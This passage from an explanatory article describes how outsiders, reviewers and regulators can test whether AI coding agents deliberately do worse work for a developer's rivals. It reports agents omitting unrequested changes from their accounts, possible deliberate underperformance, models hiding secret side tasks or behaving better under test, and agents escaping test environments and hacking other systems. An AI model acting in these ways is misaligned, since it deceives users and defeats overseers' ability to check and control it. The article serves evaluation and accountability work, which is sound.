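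Gemini's confession was also more useful as evidence than Claude's apologies, because the project lead had asked narrow questions whose answers were stored on a disk. The researchers could compare what Gemini admitted with a record of everything it had done. Users can likewise ask an agent to list every change it made that they didn't request, then compare the list with the project's version history. An omission is evidence even if the agent later apologises for it.

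### A sound outside test

A tester should begin with a claim that the results could contradict, such as "Claude Code completes fewer tasks when the project will compete with Anthropic". Each task needs two versions that are identical except for one line in the project's description. One version might describe the project as a future rival to Claude, and the other as a future rival to an old spelling checker. Both mention competition, so that alone can't explain a difference in the results. The tester should choose tasks that the agent usually but not always completes and that no published restriction covers.

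The tester should run the two versions in random order, each in a fresh session. Companies often change their services, so if all the spelling-checker sessions ran on Monday and all the Claude sessions on Thursday, an update on Wednesday could cause a difference in the results. A company can also place restrictions on individual customers, so if the test uses several accounts, each should run both versions equally often.

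The model version and the harness (the software that gives the model its tools and decides when it stops) must stay the same throughout. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and found that the same model's success rate differed by up to 8 percentage points between harnesses. The computing needed per solved task differed by as much as a factor of 40. Someone who tried Claude in one harness and Gemini in another could easily mistake the effect of the harness for a difference between the models.

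Testers should ignore the agent's reports on its own work when scoring it. Du counted a kernel as a success only if it compiled, gave correct results on newly generated inputs and ran faster than the original. Zafar, who builds tools for coding agents, adds that a check can pass, fail or not finish. Many systems treat an unfinished check as a pass. In a sabotage test, the tester should count unfinished checks, refusals and visible fallbacks separately and publish the counts for each version. Leaving them out could hide the effect being tested for.

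The tester should choose the time limit, the number of tasks and the main comparison before seeing any results, and should publish every session. Others can then check the scoring and see what the agent did when it failed.

The tester can also check that the test works by adding an instruction to the system prompt to do slightly worse work for rivals, then running the whole procedure to see whether the scores fall. If they don't, a clean result on the ordinary product means very little.

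### How many tasks it takes

A few striking failures are poor evidence, because an agent's results can vary between identical runs. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, reports that researchers at Shandong University ran coding agents on 45 especially hard tasks and found that repeating an unchanged setup altered the outcome of about 13% of them. A user who tries a task once for a supposed rival and once for a florist will therefore quite often see a difference that is due to chance.

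The number of tasks needed depends on the two success rates, p₁ and p₂. For each version it is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 80% to 70%, this comes to 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 tasks in each version.

| Success rate without the trigger | Success rate with it | Tasks needed in each version |
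|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | about 80 |
| 80% | 70% | about 290 |
| 80% | 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% | 79% | about 25,600 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. By the same formula, detecting a rise in vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%, as in CrowdStrike's DeepSeek study, takes about 410 programs of each kind, so an ordinary customer in Tibet would not have noticed it.

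Two sets of 290 tasks make 580 sessions, fewer than the 855 that Du ran. Running each task both with and without the suspected trigger can reduce the number further, because some tasks are hard whatever the project is for. If 15% of tasks fail only with the trigger and 5% fail only without it, the success rate still falls by 10 points, but about 155 tasks, or 310 sessions, would be enough to detect the fall.

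Testing many suspected triggers at once requires more tasks. A tester who tries ten harmless triggers at the usual 5% threshold has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A 0.5% threshold for each trigger keeps the overall risk near 5%, but raises the number of tasks needed from 290 to about 490.

If 290 tasks in each version gave success rates of exactly 80% and 70%, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. This result would show that the line about competing with Claude made the product worse, but the cause might be a rule in the prompt, a trained habit or the model's own values. Finding out which would require access to information inside the company.

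### What an invited reviewer sees

In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, the unredacted version of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage of its own accord. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists eight routes to disaster from that report, including sabotage of research at other large AI developers.

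Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version of the report. METR judged that publishing them would have done the company some harm without telling the public much about the risk, though it thought some of the information in one passage could have been released. Anthropic said it removed four of the five to protect intellectual property. METR thought that label appropriate, but noted that one of the four was commercially sensitive and contained no actual intellectual property. Checking the redactions is useful because readers of the public report can't tell whether a passage was removed to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

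Being able to ask questions may have mattered more than seeing the hidden text. Anthropic answered over two dozen questions. METR learned that an automated check of the tasks used in training had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic's staff had reviewed those tasks by hand to check that they seemed no more worrying than the rest, which made METR less concerned. METR also learned of flaws in an experiment on how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a secret side task. Because of the flaws, the model was probably less capable of this than Anthropic had reported, but METR also became more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in other experiments.

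METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It was unsure about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide bad intentions from the company's tests, partly because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. METR also said that its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

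The review would not have settled the November dispute, because it dealt with a model's own actions and with catastrophes, and a developer's rule to give rivals poorer code would be neither. But a reviewer with the same sort of access could check Arbus's statement about serving time fairly quickly by reading the serving code and its settings, then comparing a sample of logged requests with what the model received. The developer would have to agree that the reviewer could publish the result even if it was unwelcome.

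Outside testers can review a model before its release. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes testing by METR among its pre-deployment evaluations. METR tested how much the model could speed up AI research, not whether it treated some users worse than others. METR can advise a company to delay a model but cannot force it to.

### Legal powers

A government can demand records that a company would rather keep private. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had ordered Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over documents. The order reportedly covered material on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding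 Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

Documents and sworn testimony can show whether somebody weakened the answers on purpose, which no outside test can establish. An email ordering worse answers for a competitor would be far better evidence of intent than the results of a thousand coding tasks. The inquiry began before Schirano's post, and nothing public shows that it covers the sabotage claims. But the agency polices deceptive business practices, so a company takes a legal risk if it falsely and publicly denies weakening its answers.

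The FTC acts after a suspected violation. It doesn't approve AI models before they go on sale, but a settlement can also apply to a company's later products.

The European Commission has more technical powers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Act lets it request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Its officials could in principle run the matched test on a competitor's behalf and then look for the cause.

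They would need a legal reason to start. The Act ties these evaluations to a provider's legal duties and to "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. Quietly giving a few rivals worse service might not qualify, but falsely describing the model in legally required documents might. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that month because AI agents at both companies had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

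These powers also mostly apply too late to stop a release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. According to The Next Web, some lawyers have argued that the Act therefore does not cover the escaped agents. The Commission can force a company to change or withdraw a model once people are using it, and that prospect may make developers more careful before release.

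### When the supplier is itself the risk

A buyer can act before a model goes into use and doesn't need to prove anything first. The US Department of Defense did so in 2026 when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government would not accept any restrictions.

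A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, made under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

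The majority reasoned that the government needed to find only that the supplier could change the model's behaviour, not that the model had a backdoor or had given a bad answer. This concern is sound, because a clean test result applies to the model as it was on the day of the test, and the company running the servers can alter it the next morning. But nearly every company that serves its own models has the same ability. A buyer who treats it as disqualifying cannot tell a trustworthy supplier from a malicious one, and an official who wants to punish a supplier for its opinions can always cite it.

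Most customers would do better to limit a supplier's ability to change the model unnoticed than to ban the supplier. A buyer can run a downloadable model on its own machines, where no outsider can change the weights or the prompt without being noticed, though the weights may already contain self-protective behaviour. A company that rents its model, as the parcel company does, can ask for a contract that fixes the version, requires notice of any change made at serving time and lets an independent engineer inspect the settings. It can also test each new version before customers use it, by running its few hundred paired polite and rude conversations about lost parcels and counting the refund forms.
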